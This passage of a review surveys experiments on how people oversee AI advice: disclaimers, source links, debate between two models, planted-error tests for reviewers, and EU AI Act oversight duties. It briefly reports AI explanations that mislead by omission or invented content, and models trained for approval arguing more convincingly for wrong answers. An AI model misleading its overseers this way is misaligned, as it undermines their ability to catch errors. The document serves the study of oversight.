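Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried three changes to advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two law-school logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They gave their own answers before seeing the advice, which was right about half the time on the logic questions.

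One group saw a reminder to verify the information. A second saw coloured highlights on words the model had given a low probability. A third read an argument that did not state the answer, so they had to work it out themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
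| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer improved both figures. The other two changes significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but acceptance of right advice seems to have fallen too. With highlighting, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 18 points and acceptance of right advice by 14. If those figures held elsewhere, highlighting would cause more mistakes than it prevented whenever the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements.

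The disclaimer also added little reading time, whereas leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars. But the evidence for disclaimers comes from two logic questions. The disclaimer did not clearly improve reliance on the jar estimates, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every answer.

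### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources give readers something to check the AI's answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links with 308 people and a set of hard factual questions. A simulated language model was right half the time and gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

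| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Minutes spent when right | Minutes spent when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Showing people only sources raised their agreement with the AI's right answers by about 6 points and lowered their agreement with its wrong answers by 10. People took about 11 seconds longer with sources when the AI was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers, but it also made people accept more right answers. The combination would therefore give more correct judgments than sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. An overseer whose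 main job is to catch errors would do better with sources alone.

Most people (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, yet they still accepted the wrong answer most of the time.

The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, so poor or invented sources could do harm. Good sources let readers compare the answer with independent evidence, whereas the doctors who saw a text explanation with a heat map could only compare two explanations from the same system.

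People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the figures it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

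Only three explanations contained contradictions, and all three supported wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting contradictions would also make people reject right answers. Contradictions may also become rarer, since Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval made its arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

### Setting two models against each other

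A misleading explanation often depends on what it leaves out. In the hiring experiment described earlier, the AI's case against a candidate didn't mention that the company had hired a similar person. A second AI arguing for the candidate would have had a reason to mention that person. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a procedure of this kind called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that when one system points out a flaw, the judge can recognise it even if they could not have found it alone.

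In an early success for debate, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. Two copies of a model that had the text argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% without help.

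In tests with AI judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it. The debaters improved faster at defending right answers than at defending wrong ones.

The genuine quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could make up a different version of the story and the judge could not tell. When judges chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer argued poorly.

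People often have opinions before they hear any argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical of them. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Among people with mainstream views, debate did better than a single adviser because they abandoned right answers less often. Those who started with the right answer ended with the wrong one about 13% of the time after a debate and 36% of the time after hearing a single adviser. Those who started with the wrong answer corrected it a little over 40% of the time with either. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was not significant. Each session took about 11 minutes, which is far too long for a screener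 with two and a half minutes per proposal.

The newest trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person judged one question with two possible answers, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debates were at most 600 words in total, or about two and a half minutes of reading.

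This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The people with a single adviser started ten points higher. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the final difference of about nine points could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people did only slightly better than random guessing.

All three studies also had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Commercial systems are usually right more often than that, so a company choosing a review procedure would need to compare debate with its AI's ordinary answers, preferably ones that cite sources.

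Carro and colleagues list earlier experiments in which debate did not help. When the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate doesn't consistently beat a judge who answers alone. Another study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge must also be able to assess the objections, which is hard for people reading arguments for and against an answer to a calculus question they cannot solve. Two copies of the same model may both miss the same mistake.

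Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI to save time does not reliably work. In one set of tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

### Planting known errors

An organisation doesn't have to guess which of these results apply to its own reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers know little about how people oversee AI at work. A planted-error test can measure this directly:

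1. Collect past cases in which the right answer is known, including real mistakes by the AI and the explanations it gave with them.
2. Mix these cases into ordinary work, and make sure that no planted error can affect a patient or customer.
3. Randomly decide which reviewers see the explanation with each case.
4. Record the share of wrong outputs they accept, the share of right outputs they reject and the time they take.
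5. Repeat the test after any change to the AI, the explanations or the workload.

A test that plants errors for reviewers to catch should use the AI's real mistakes, because an invented error may be too easy to spot and an invented explanation may be more or less convincing than a real one. The test should also include correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

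*Tailored to you* (2026) used a simple version of the idea. Participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten of the assistant's 20 suggestions were impossible, and the researchers counted how many of those each participant submitted. Dror and Wertheim's study of fingerprint examiners, described earlier, shows that researchers can also add test cases to professionals' normal work.

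A reliable test needs more planted errors than an organisation might expect. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors without explanations and 50% with them, the organisation needs about 390 planted errors in each group, or 780 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a team reviews 400 outputs a day and 5% of them contain planted errors, the test takes 39 working days. Detecting a drop from 60% to 40% would take fewer than 100 planted errors per group.

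Planted errors may also make reviewers more careful. If planting errors raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 5%, and reviewers earn the same reward for catching a planted error as a real one, checking becomes worth five times as much effort under Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit calculation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend testing reviewers with planted errors and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. If the score becomes a target, reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

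### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. They must also stay alert to automation bias and overreliance.

Having a reviewer in place doesn't guarantee any of these abilities. Green objected in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight assume abilities that people lack. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and similarly argue that such frameworks include little about whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision.

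Much of the evidence supports this objection. Even very experienced radiologists made mistakes when they saw wrong suggestions for mammograms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. Reviewers who know about automation bias can still miss errors, so a company that only trains its staff to be aware of it may gain a false sense of security. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch would better test whether the oversight works.

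Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should design AI systems around what overseers need. They focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. The person may get so many requests that they stop reading them closely. They may also lose the skill to notice mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation. People get less practice as machines become more capable, but they must still step in when something unusual happens.

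Proposed remedies include changes to review procedures and working conditions as well as better explanations. Developers could have reviewers record their own view first, ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and group related actions so that reviewers can assess them together. Employers could limit the length of shifts, have staff regularly do the task without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving an output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise treats workload and conflicts between roles as part of good oversight, and notes that tests of compliance with oversight rules will have to cover such working conditions.

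Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records would not be enough, because explanations can themselves be wrong or make people trust the system too much, and no interface can fix an exhausting workload. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen.

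Their paper argues for these measures but does not test them together, and the evidence for each one is uneven. Asking for the reviewer's view first has some support from Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs and Xu and colleagues' experiment with doctors. But Bo and colleagues' participants also answered first, and with unchanged advice they still switched to a wrong answer more than half the time. Breaks, shorter shifts and practice without AI take up staff time, and an employer could use planted errors to find out whether they are worth that time.
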